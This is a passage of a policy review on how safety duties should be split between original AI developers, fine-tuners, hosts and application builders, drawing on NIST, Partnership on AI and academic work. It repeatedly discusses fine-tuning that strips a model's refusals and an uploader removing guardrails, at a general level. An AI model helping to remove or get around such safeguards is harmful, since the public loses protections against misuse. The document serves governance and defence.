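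The argument fits paid interfaces best, because those are what the paper mainly examines. A modifier with downloaded weights can test the model directly, which is enough for some risks. For example, it can check whether the model still refuses to write malware without seeing the original training data. But open weights make the horizon worse for the original developer, which may not be able to see even the first step.

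Better communication would solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation that uses a system. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not realise it has created one, or may have made something that becomes risky only in combination with another company's work. A duty to share information would help with the first. In the other two cases, nobody has the information yet, so someone has to run tests to produce it.

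These problems also need different solutions. If every engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed accepted the duties they had disowned, dislocated accountability would largely disappear. The accountability horizon would remain, and so would the problem of many hands, because it would still be hard to assign blame for a joint result.

### How early choices affect later parties

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues give a mathematical version of the claim that information deteriorates along a supply chain. They represent the chain as a graph, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever someone builds from it. Their first case study concerns a hiring tool that relies on other companies' models, for instance to read CVs. If the law required the employer to explain each decision, the employer could examine its own model but would have to rely on its suppliers for explanations of theirs.

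An explanation here is an estimate of how small changes in the input would change the output. Let e₁ be the expected squared error in the explanation of the final model, and e_d the error for the earliest model in a chain of d models. The paper proves that

e₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) · e_d + C₄(1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy each explanation is. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain if C₃ is greater than 1. With C₃ = 2, for example, a chain of four models could multiply the earliest error by eight, and the second term adds the errors made along the way. In simulations with small networks, explanations passed along longer chains pointed further away from the ones that a party with access to every model would have given. A rejected applicant who followed the passed-along advice would also have had to change more to get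 a different decision.

This result applies when one company's model uses the output of another's and each company keeps its own model private. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model has the full model and could compute an explanation directly. The result is therefore more relevant to customers of paid interfaces than to people who modify downloaded weights.

The second case study is closer to fine-tuning. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The background of the picture, land or water, stood in for a characteristic such as race that ought not to influence the answer. They trained original models with a fairness penalty,

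loss = classification error + α × unfairness,

and then fine-tuned them with a penalty of their own. In both stages α ranged from 0, meaning no penalty, to 25.6, and the researchers tried three definitions of fairness.

Modifiers could undo the fairness that the original developer had built in, which agrees with earlier research. But the stronger the original penalty, the more accuracy a modifier had to give up for a given level of fairness in the fine-tuned model. The original developer's choice of which kind of fairness to use also affected this trade-off more than the modifier's choice did. The researchers do not take this as an argument against fairness penalties. They used fairness as an example, and expect many other early design choices, including the choice to do nothing, to have similar effects.

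Bird classifiers are very different from chatbots, and the experiment did not measure refusals, but it undermines two simple ways of assigning responsibility. The original developer can't claim that its safeguards will survive in every derivative, because a modifier can remove them. The modifier made the last change, but it may be working within limits that it neither chose nor knows about.

### After something goes wrong

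Lost responsibility also affects what happens to people after a system harms them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) distinguishes four responses. Recourse is action by either the responsible party or the person harmed to stop the harm. Repair corrects the harm, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it occurs. Each may require a different party. For example, the organisation that runs a system can usually switch it off but may be unable to correct a fault in the underlying model.

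Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues describe how AI supply chains can create a "nobody's fault" environment. A supplier updates its model and introduces an error into a product that another company has built on it. That company blames the supplier, the supplier blames the way the company integrated the model, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next. Few companies keep records good enough to settle the argument. The smaller company may also have signed terms it could not negotiate and have no other supplier available.

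*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined how organisations responded to 1,060 AI-related incidents and found that responses were concentrated in early, symbolic stages. This is consistent with responsibility getting lost between companies, but it doesn't show that supply chains are the cause, because a single company that knew it was at fault and didn't want to pay would probably respond the same way.

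### The hospital and its developer

In Case A, where the hospital's fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, the original developer can truthfully say that it tested the model it released. The hospital team can truthfully say that it started from a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and checked the summaries it wanted the model to write. The host that supplied the original model has never seen the fine-tuned version, and the doctors see little except its summaries.

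Yet two parties, one step apart, shaped the model's behaviour, and the hospital controls both the weights and their use, so this is not really a chain with nobody in charge. The hospital could run the refusal test without learning anything about the original training data. Dislocated accountability doesn't quite describe the situation either, because the engineers in the interviews recognised a possible harm and assigned it to someone else, whereas the hospital team doesn't know there is a test to run.

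Dislocation could easily follow once somebody told the team about the test. The team might leave it to the original developer, as the translation engineer left bias to the next engineer, or decide that medical software staff were not qualified to judge answers about weapons. The original developer would therefore have to name the test in its warning and say that the modifier should run it. Located accountability gives the developer a reason to provide that warning without knowing who will read it, and gives the hospital a reason to look for one.

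If a staff member did get harmful help from the summariser, the hospital could stop it at once by switching the model off. Fixing the problem would be harder, and much harder than preventing it would have been. The hospital could go back to the original model and lose the better summaries, or add safety examples to the model's training, which only partly restored refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues.

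The biology company in Case C is in a more difficult position, and the accountability horizon matters more there. A reliable assessment needs both the company's knowledge of what it taught the model and the original developer's knowledge of how it evaluated the earlier version. The developer may also hold the private test questions. But the company has only downloaded a file, and may have nobody at the developer to ask.

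## Reasons for placing a duty on one party rather than another

Arguments about who should carry a safety duty usually appeal to one of five facts about a party: it caused the risk, it controls the model, it knows about the danger, it could reduce the danger most cheaply, or it profits from the model. All five are true of a company that designs, builds and sells its own product, so there is no need to distinguish them in that case, but when someone modifies another developer's model, some may be true of the original developer and others of the modifier.

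### Five grounds for a duty

The most intuitive reason to place a duty on a party is that it caused the risk, and aviation law relies on this reason. Williams and colleagues explain that a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole plane, even if another company built it. When a model loses refusals after fine-tuning, the loss may have two causes. In Case A, the hospital's training weakened the refusals, but they might have survived if the original developer had made them more robust.

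A duty achieves nothing if the party that bears it lacks the control to carry it out. How much control the original developer keeps depends on how it releases the model, according to *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023), a blog post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. A developer that sells access through an interface keeps most of its control, while one that publishes the weights loses control over later use.

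In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) argues that developers who keep more control over a model should bear more responsibility. On its own, this principle would let a developer shed duties by publishing its model's weights. But the developer controls the decision to publish, which is a reason to give it duties that it can perform before publishing. Küspert and colleagues want the same standards of design, quality and reliability to apply however a model is released, to avoid distorting the market, although developers could meet them in different ways.

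A party that knows of a danger can reasonably be required to warn others about it. American makers of food additives, for example, must print directions that keep food producers within safe limits. An original developer could similarly tell modifiers that fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Actual knowledge is an awkward basis for heavier duties, though, because a rule that covered only parties who knew of a danger would reward parties for not looking for one. It makes more sense to base those duties on what a party could find out with reasonable effort.

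The idea of cheap prevention comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The cost of an accident should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whether or not that party is morally at fault. Brown applies a similar principle, which he calls efficacy, by asking who can most easily identify a risk and who is best placed to reduce it. He points out that an error in one widely used model can spread to hundreds of products, so it may be more efficient for the original developer to fix it once.

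Splitting a duty into tasks for different parties often takes the least work overall. Suppose a good refusal test takes 40 hours to write and one hour to run. If 1,000 modifiers each wrote and ran their own, they would spend 41,000 hours. If the original developer wrote one test for all of them to run, the total would be 1,040 hours. The modifiers would have to run it themselves because the original developer doesn't have the modified models.

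The remaining reason to place a duty on a party is that it profits from the model. It seems unfair for a company to keep a model's earnings and leave the losses to others, and a company with earnings can pay for precautions. But Küspert and colleagues note that developers of open models mostly earn money indirectly, for instance by selling hosting, support or a more advanced version. A developer may therefore earn nothing identifiable from a particular derivative. Küspert and colleagues also want policymakers to distinguish volunteers from companies that publish models as a commercial strategy. Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay for a test than for deciding who should run it.

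The five grounds give different answers in the three cases.

| Ground | Case A: the hospital's summariser | Case B: the upload with its refusals removed | Case C: the biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | Hospital, perhaps with the original developer | Uploader | Company |
| Controls the model | Hospital | Host, for the copy on its site; nobody, for all the copies already out | Company |
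| Knows of the danger | Original developer, in general terms | Uploader | Each knows part: the company its training, the original developer its evaluation |
| Could reduce it most cheaply | Original developer by writing a test, hospital by running it | Uploader, by not uploading; otherwise the host | Original developer by supplying a test, company by running it |
| Profits | Hospital | Perhaps nobody | Company |

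In Case A, the hospital caused the problem and can fix it, but the original developer is more likely to know about it. This favours requiring the developer to warn and the hospital to test. In Case B, nearly every reason supports placing the duty on the uploader, who could have prevented the harm with no effort. But the uploader wants the refusals gone, so the duty will work only if somebody can enforce it. The host has a weaker connection to the harm but may be the only party that would respond to a rule. In Case C, the company is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it may be unable to do the evaluation without help.

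Brown discusses *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which New York's highest court held that Buick should have tested the parts of its cars before selling them. The driver and the dealer could not have inspected the manufacturing process. Commentators use the decision to support placing duties on large technology suppliers. But the part that failed was a wheel Buick had bought from another manufacturer, so one could equally compare Buick to the modifier, who builds a product around someone else's component. The court expected "ordinary and simple tests", which would include a refusal test, so the comparison works fairly well for the hospital. It works less well for the biology company, because an evaluation for biological weapons is neither ordinary nor simple.

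### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which governments could combine: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, or adding no new regulation and relying on existing law and voluntary guidance. They focus on the European Union and the United Kingdom, and assume that governments will regulate original developers in some form.

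Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against a risky modification without waiting for the original developer. It could, for example, order the company in Case C to test its biology model. Well-meaning modifiers would also learn what the law requires of them, and even a light duty such as registration would let regulators know who the modifiers are and what they do.

The main drawback of placing duties on modifiers is how many of them there are. Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms, some of which might leave the market, or ignore the rules if they thought enforcement was unlikely. Williams and colleagues also worry that if thousands of modifiers had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), there might not be enough experts to write them well or enough officials to check them. Some modifiers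 would also lack the access or information to identify or fix the risk. Williams and colleagues would therefore ideally regulate a modifier only if its change had made the risk unacceptable, or was likely to, and if a duty on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk.

Placing the duties on original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. It also builds on existing practice. Several developers already monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and assess a model's capabilities with allowance for later improvements. A legal requirement would extend these practices to developers that don't follow them.

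If only original developers have duties, the regulator might have no power over a modifier who makes a model dangerous. Developers could also exploit this gap. If the law forbids a developer to train its model on certain hazardous data but doesn't restrict modifiers, the developer could set up a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, and have it do the training. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work, regardless of which company carries it out. That would cover a subsidiary, but not an unrelated modifier who did the same thing.

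Duties on original developers could make them too cautious. A developer that might face penalties for its customers' changes has a reason to ban fine-tuning, or to store customers' conversations for long periods in case it has to prove that it monitored them. Many possible safety measures are also impractical for open-weight models, because a developer can't revoke access to a file on someone else's computer.

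Without new regulation, tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, would still apply. In principle, it requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others. It can cover dangers that no legislator anticipated, and it imposes costs only after somebody suffers harm. Modifiers may find it hard to argue that harm was unforeseeable, since someone who adapts a model for one field can more easily predict what might go wrong there.

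The injured person, however, has to show that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, and usually knows far less about the model than the defendant. In Case A, the hospital and the original developer could each blame the other's training. Governments could make such claims easier, for example by presuming a developer responsible unless it showed otherwise, but courts tend to develop tort law slowly. Compensation is also a poor remedy for the most severe risks, since no small company could pay for the results of a biological attack.

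Voluntary guidance requires no legislation and lets governments try out a rule before making it compulsory. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might also consider whether the developer followed the guidance. But many modifiers may not follow it because they have little time or money, and the person in Case B would ignore it.

### Guidance first, rules for modifiers last

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments immediately issue voluntary guidance for both parties, and include duties concerning later modification when they introduce regulation for original developers. They also recommend monitoring harm from modified models in the meantime, and regulating a limited group of modifiers if enough harm continues despite the other measures.

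Under the proposed guidance, modifiers should start from models whose developers provide technical documentation, a clear policy on responsible use and a way to report incidents. They should then update the documentation, report incidents promptly, and avoid changes likely to increase risk. If they suspect a change has increased risk, they should assess it, perhaps with the original developer, and deploy the model only if they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

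Original developers should explain which modifications are dangerous and which they prohibit, recommend tests for modified models, and label versions clearly so that people can trace a derivative to its source. Where possible, they should warn modifiers whose changes seem to have increased risk. Williams and colleagues also want developers to invest in safeguards that are harder to remove, encourage incident reports, and tell governments which modifications worry them most.

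These two sets of advice depend on each other. Advice to investigate suspected risks wouldn't help the hospital by itself, because the hospital has no reason to suspect a problem. The original developer could help by recommending in its documentation a refusal test for every fine-tuned version.

The sequence suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones, because waiting for even one confirmed case of a biological attack would be too late. It avoids burdening thousands of modifiers on the basis of thin evidence, but it makes regulation of modifiers depend on evidence that is hard to collect. Governments could wait too long because nobody had identified the models involved. Williams and colleagues ask policymakers to investigate whether a modified model was behind each harm, and that work would need to start well before any regulation of modifiers.

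### How rules for modifiers alone can backfire

There is also an economic argument against regulating only modifiers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the relationship as a game. The original developer moves first and brings the product to safety level β₀. The modifier then raises it to β₁, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, their profits are

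original developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

modifier: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the original developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each party. Because the costs are squared, each additional improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the parties split revenue equally and the other constants are all 1, as in the paper's examples. Without regulation, each party adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Suppose the law then requires the modifier to deliver a product whose safety is at least 0.49. Even though the product already exceeded that level, the original developer can now skip safety work entirely, knowing that the modifier must make up the difference. The modifier still earns a tiny profit, so it goes ahead.

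| Rule | Original developer's safety level | Final safety level | Original developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Modifier must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Original developer must reach 0.5 and modifier 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule slightly reduces safety and costs the modifier nearly all its profit, while the original developer earns more because it no longer pays for any safety work. When the law binds both parties, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. The law makes their commitments credible, whereas under a private agreement each would have been tempted to cut back after the other had committed.

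Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule on the modifier will reduce safety whenever both parties get a share of the revenue. A requirement at or above the safety level reached without regulation can't reduce safety in this way. In a more complex version, where the parties also invest in performance, their simulations again favour regulating both.

However, the modifier in the game can only add safety, so the game leaves out the main problem with fine-tuning, which is that it can remove safety. The game also assumes that safer products earn more and that the two parties share the revenue. Cases A and B fit these assumptions badly, since the hospital and the uploader both made the model less safe and neither pays the original developer. The result is more relevant to customers who modify a model through a paid interface. In that setting, it gives some support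 to Williams and colleagues' decision to regulate original developers first, although in the game regulating them alone may not achieve the highest level of safety either.

### Would duties on original developers end open release?

Defenders of open models fear that requiring original developers to prevent dangerous fine-tuning would make publishing weights impossible or too risky. A company that sold access to its model could try to comply by screening its customers, but a company that wanted to publish weights could comply only by withholding them.

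That would have drawbacks. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, argues that open models promote competition, speed up innovation and distribute power. Small businesses can choose among open models, which are often cheaper than closed ones, and outsiders can examine open models more easily. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, safety depends on both the model and the whole system around it, including its filters and the setting in which people use it. More than 1,800 people signed a 2023 letter that presented openness as a remedy for safety problems.

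The point about the whole system is a good argument for giving the hospital some duties, since the original developer cannot know who will use the summariser or what filters surround it. It is less persuasive in Case B, because anyone who downloads that model can run it without filters.

Brown shares some of the defenders' doubts. He thinks legal duties on the online distribution of open components might achieve little without an international agreement, because developers in other countries would keep publishing. The duties could also slow research into the harms they were meant to prevent. He cautiously compares them to the failed American attempts to control the spread of encryption software in the 1980s and 1990s. Many of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so his point about other countries is stronger than it was in 2023.

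Even so, he supports some duties for original developers. He wants governments to require standardised documentation from companies that put AI models on the British market. He also reports a proposal from Mozilla to exempt non-commercial open releases from regulation if their developers give modifiers the information they need to comply. The original developer would then have to provide information, while most other duties would fall to the modifier. That might be enough for the hospital, but in Case C it would work only if the information included a usable evaluation, which the original developer might have good reason to keep private.

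Much of the disagreement is about which duties a law would impose. Before releasing a model openly, the original developer can test how it behaves after fine-tuning and publish warnings. A law could require this without preventing open release, unless the tests revealed a serious danger. But developers give up control of a model when they release it openly, so requiring them to supervise every later modification would rule out open release.

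Several proposals therefore make the release decision depend on risk. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) describes open release as a "positive and enduring feature" of AI development. But its eighteen signatories, including staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Anthropic, supported gradual or restricted release for some models with unusually dangerous capabilities. They also wanted decisions to consider marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

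Tiers would spare most original developers the heaviest duties. But marginal risk is hard to apply to modification because every release changes the comparison. A developer could argue that its model adds little danger because a modifier could start from a rival's model instead, and the rival could say the same. Each release might then look acceptable even if the releases together made dangerous derivatives much easier to produce.

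### Contracts and indemnities

A contract can determine who eventually pays, whichever party the law holds responsible. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other, such as the cost of a lawsuit. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid interface, the modified model injures someone, and a court orders the original developer to pay £1 million. If the customer has agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer can recover the money from the customer. The developer could also agree to indemnify the customer, as Williams and colleagues note. They cite OpenAI's 2023 business terms as an example of a developer disclaiming liability for its customers' modifications.

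An indemnity transfers the cost of a harm but not the ability to prevent it. The customer in this example may have to pay for a fault in the original model that it could neither see nor repair. Contracts can also assign tasks, which may be more useful. In Brown's example, the customer watches for errors and the supplier must correct the ones it hears about. This matches each duty to the party that can perform it and gives the customer someone to contact when a problem appears.

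Small customers may be unable to get such terms. Brown expects that the original developer will often be much larger than the company building on its model, and will offer a standard contract that the smaller company must accept or refuse. The developer can then use its bargaining power to leave the cost with the smaller company, even if that company is less able to reduce the risk. Brown suggests that regulators issue guidance on AI contracts, as Japan's government has done. He also points to the 2023 American cybersecurity strategy, which aimed to stop software makers from using contracts to disclaim liability.

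An indemnity is also worth no more than the assets of whoever gives it. The ten-person company in Case C could promise to cover any loss its biology model caused, but it would go bankrupt long before paying for a serious attack. Bateman and colleagues suggest encouraging or requiring AI companies to buy large amounts of insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to demand precautions. But Brown cites an American review which found that insurers lacked the data and expertise to do much to reduce cyber incidents. They would probably know even less about modified models, since few harms have been traced to them.

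When a model's weights are open, the only agreement between the original developer and the modifier may be a licence that neither side negotiated. Bateman and colleagues propose funds to pay for lawsuits against people who breach a model's licence by misusing it. In Case B, somebody would first have to identify the uploader, and winning the lawsuit would not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded.

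## Dividing duties by role: the Partnership on AI and government safety institutes

Published guidance can reach modifiers who have no contract with the original developer. Much of it assigns duties by role, listing the precautions that each kind of organisation, such as a host or a modifier, should take. An organisation can usually work out its own role without running a test or asking a regulator, so this guidance is easy to adopt voluntarily. The Partnership on AI and the US government's AI Safety Institute have each written a detailed scheme. Both assign most of the duties to the original developer and offer modifiers fairly little guidance.

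### Fifteen measures and four roles

The Partnership's scheme came out of a workshop it ran with GitHub in April 2024. In the report that followed in July, Srikumar and colleagues set out 15 measures. Ten are meant to prevent harm, for example by filtering training data or evaluating a model before release. Two help to detect harm afterwards, through monitoring and channels for reporting incidents. The remaining three are responses: penalties for users who break the rules, plans for withdrawing a model, and regular public reports on use and violations.

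The report's appendix lists one or more primary actors for each measure, and sometimes a secondary one. The following totals are counts of those entries.

| Role | Primary actor | Secondary actor | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Modifier | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Host | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Application builder | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The scheme gives the original developer a part in every duty except moderating hosted models, penalizing violations, and adding safety measures for a particular use. The modifier has primary responsibility only for the last of these and shares it with the application builder, so no task falls to the modifier alone.

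Srikumar and colleagues use the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent to show how the work can be divided. The original developer can screen its training data, and both the developer and the modifier can add filters. Hosts can remove models tailored to produce such images, application builders can detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can limit their spread. This is a good argument for assigning duties to several roles, since if one party fails, the others may still stop some of the images. This division also covers hosts and application builders, which a rule aimed only at original developers would miss. However, each party may rely on the others to catch the problem.

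### What a secondary actor has to do

The appendix defines a secondary actor as one that "should consider, adapt, or support" the measure. The report's summary table marks the same roles with a question mark, meaning "merits exploration". A secondary role is therefore closer to an open question than to a duty. A modifier could consider running a safety evaluation, decide against it, and still have done what the definition requires.

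Modifiers are secondary for seven measures, including most of those that matter after fine-tuning: filtering training data, safety evaluations, guidance for later users, durable safeguards, monitoring, incident reporting and plans for withdrawal. But the explanatory text is mostly about the original developer. The section on training data gives no advice about the data a modifier adds. The section on evaluations describes tests before the original release, which can include fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible, and mentions modifiers only as one of the parties that can let outside researchers test a model. The closest the text comes to a warning about lost refusals is a remark that modifiers "could seek to preserve or augment" the original safeguards. A team would have to work out for itself that preserving them means testing them before and after training.

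The advice on the modifier's primary duty is more concrete. Modifiers and application builders should add filters suited to their use, keep checking that outputs are safe and unbiased for that use, and monitor for problems. Srikumar and colleagues admit that this may be expensive for small organisations.

Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge this looseness, describing the table as an initial consensus and listing which actor is best suited to each measure as an open question. They also knew how responsibility gets lost, since they cite the interviews by Widder and Nafus and the work of Cobbe, Veale and Singh, and thank Widder and Veale for their help. They propose better communication and documentation along the chain. That would help modifiers who read the documentation, but being listed as secondary still gives modifiers a reason to leave the work to the primary actor.

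### Reckless use and deliberate misuse

Srikumar and colleagues suggest that more open code, data and documentation can reduce reckless use, but that deliberate misuse may require protection outside the model, such as security procedures at biological laboratories.

The distinction is sensible, but the role table doesn't reflect it. The uploader in Case B removes safety guardrails from an open model, which is the report's own example of misuse. Yet the table gives the uploader the same duties as the hospital in Case A, because both are modifiers. The scheme's measures for Case B come from the host's row, which makes the host a primary actor for moderation and penalties. A host could also check a model's documentation before accepting an upload. Srikumar and colleagues warn that such checks would be awkward for developers who publish frequent revisions, and might turn a neutral platform into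 a publisher.

Case C fits neither category well, because the biology company's work could enable someone else's misuse even though the company means no harm and may know a lot about biology.

### The expanded guidance

The Partnership had published advice for original developers the year before the workshop. In November 2024 it expanded this advice to cover modifiers, hosts and application builders, after public comments asked for more attention to their roles. The open-release checklist in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) repeats the 15 measures and keeps the modifier's entries exactly as they were. (It does list hosts as both primary and secondary for incident reporting, which looks like a clerical error.)

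The guidance goes beyond the July report in two ways. It recommends more safety practices for models that are more capable or more widely released, and it calls for "renewed governance processes" when a significant update after deployment expands what a model can do. The second idea would suit Case C because it depends on a gain in capability rather than the name of a role. However, the checklist doesn't explain whether an outsider's fine-tuning counts as an update, or who would then have to renew the process.

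One of the three checklists covers open release of models below the frontier, and the other two cover frontier models that the developer either releases with restricted access or keeps inside its own products. None covers openly released frontier models, because the Partnership advises developers to start those with restricted access. Its description of frontier models includes those that can execute commands online or take other direct actions in the world. This ability was fairly unusual in 2024, but by late 2026 many open-weight models work as agents in this way. Read literally, the guidance would now recommend a staged release for many of the models that modifiers download on the day of release.

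The Partnership also runs an online tool that produces a tailored list of practices. According to its *Model Deployment Guidance*, the tool is for providers of foundation models, meaning original developers. A hospital team using it would have to describe someone else's model and release decision.

### Uptake since 2024

There is little evidence on whether anyone follows the scheme, and what exists concerns original developers. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations. It rated progress since 2025 on four ways of sharing information, with separate ratings for the leading organisations and the rest.

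| Practice | Leaders' progress | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate (the summary gives both) |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The ratings describe change over a year, so an organisation that started from nothing could make significant progress and still disclose little. The four practices also correspond only to the later part of the 15 measures. They don't show how many developers test a model's safeguards against fine-tuning or recommend tests to modifiers.

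*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 organisations, which include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Nvidia, which all publish prominent open-weight models, are missing. The report has no separate rating for modifiers, so it cannot show whether they have taken up any of their seven secondary duties.

The Partnership on AI concludes that developers who run their own services can track how people use their models while protecting privacy, but that guidance on reporting the effects of open models faces serious practical obstacles, which reduce reporting. The public still doesn't know how common most kinds of misuse are. Developers are also increasingly sharing information privately, which may help governments and other large companies but doesn't help outsiders who download the weights.

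Another measure of openness has worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score had dropped from 58 to 40. Developers disclosed especially little about some areas, including the use and effects of released models. The questions and the set of companies changed between the two editions, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Still, neither source suggests that modifiers receive much more information than they did when the Partnership drew up its table.

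### The American draft and its seven objectives

The US AI Safety Institute started from the risk of deliberate misuse. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) contains voluntary guidelines for reducing the risk that people use a model to harm public safety or national security. The guidelines cover harms involving such things as weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children, but not accidents.

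The guidelines apply to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the second condition, a model could pass its dangerous-capability evaluation and still be within scope because someone could easily add the capability later. The size condition leaves out small specialised models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse those too.

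The draft has seven objectives, which it breaks down into 20 practices.

| Objective | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Predict the model's abilities from similar models already in use; list who might misuse it and how |
| 2. Plan to manage the risk | Match safeguards to the predicted abilities and set aside the resources |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Guard the weights against theft, if theft would be dangerous |
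| 4. Measure the risk | Test dangerous capabilities; have skilled testers attack the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate the risk before deployment | Add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and decide how or whether to release |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse, handle incidents, and protect and reward outsiders who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose the practices | Publish reports and share methods, incidents and advice for later developers |

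In its draft, NIST directs these objectives mainly at the original developers, whom it calls "initial developers", because they know most about the model's design and starting abilities, can reduce risks early, and control how others first get access. It adds that initial developers will often share responsibility with later parties.

A single three-sentence paragraph covers modifiers, application builders and anyone who puts a system into use. It says that a system may inherit risks from the original model and that later design decisions can change those risks. It advises these parties to start from the information the original developer has shared and, if necessary, to review all seven objectives, especially the fifth and sixth.

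The short list for modifiers oddly omits the fourth objective, measuring risk, although outside evaluators and academic researchers are assigned it. The fifth objective depends on the fourth, because a developer needs measurements to estimate the remaining risk. An application builder who doesn't change the weights can perhaps use the original developer's measurements, but a company that has trained the weights on biology can't, because the training has made those measurements out of date. The draft's glossary may help explain the omission. It describes fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model to a task or to "mildly modify" its behaviour, which fits many derivatives but not Case C.

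### Allowing for modification in advance

NIST deals with later modification mostly through the original developer's tests. It recommends that testers try to get the model to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks, using better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning. If an attacker could devote more effort to this than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results.

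The developer should also consider leaving a margin of safety, in case people later learn to enhance the model or get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. If R is the measured risk, M the margin and T the highest acceptable risk, the developer would release the model only if

R + M ≤ T.

NIST doesn't write this rule as a formula or give it any units. Suppose a developer measures risk by scores on a private biology test and would not accept a score above 60. The model scores 40 as it stands and 52 after the testers fine-tune it on biology, so R is 52. The developer could release the model with a margin of 5, but with a margin of 10 it would have to add safeguards, restrict access or wait.

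The example shows how the two pieces of advice fit together. Fine-tuning during the test covers the modifications that the testers try, and the margin covers those they don't. It also shows a weakness, which is that the decision turns on two numbers the developer picks for itself. A developer eager to publish could choose a small M or a high T and still say that it had followed the guidelines. (How well any developer can foresee later changes is a further difficulty.)

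An appendix of the draft suggests several safeguards for modifiable models. Developers can use training methods that make refusals harder to remove, offer a model through an interface before publishing its weights, and consider when to let customers fine-tune it. For weights that are already public, NIST suggests that developers collect reports of misuse and work with hosts to deal with versions intended to increase misuse. This is the draft's most useful advice for Case B, and it again depends on the original developer and the host.

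### What commenters wanted

The January 2025 draft is the second. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) dates the first to 26 July 2024, with comments due by 9 September. More than 70 experts responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST then added the material on other parties in the supply chain, revised the guidelines to make them more useful to developers of open models, and gave more weight to marginal risk.

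The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, commented on the first draft and reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The two changes for open models are consistent with that account.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, wanted the first draft expanded to cover bias, discrimination and hallucination as well as weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images (CDT, 2024). It also wanted the guidance to draw on more disciplines and affected groups. It thought a narrower list of risks would encourage developers to care less about harm to marginalised people. NIST kept its focus on public safety in the second draft and referred readers to other guidance for the other risks. This leaves a gap for modifiers, because ordinary fine-tuning seems more likely to make a model biased or unreliable than to make it useful to a weapon-maker.

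In a comment on the first draft of the guidelines, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues proposed full practices for the most capable models and lighter versions for less capable ones. Several of them also wrote the paper that recommends regulating modifiers last. Under the second draft, organisations can choose practices in proportion to the risk, and a developer's size and resources may affect how it carries them out. But the draft contains no separate light version for small teams.

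The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded supply-chain guidance and proposed five changes. The first was to recommend risk thresholds. A threshold would fix T in the formula above, or at least require each developer to state it. That would make a developer's release decision easier to check, though someone would still have to justify the margin.

### A draft without a final version

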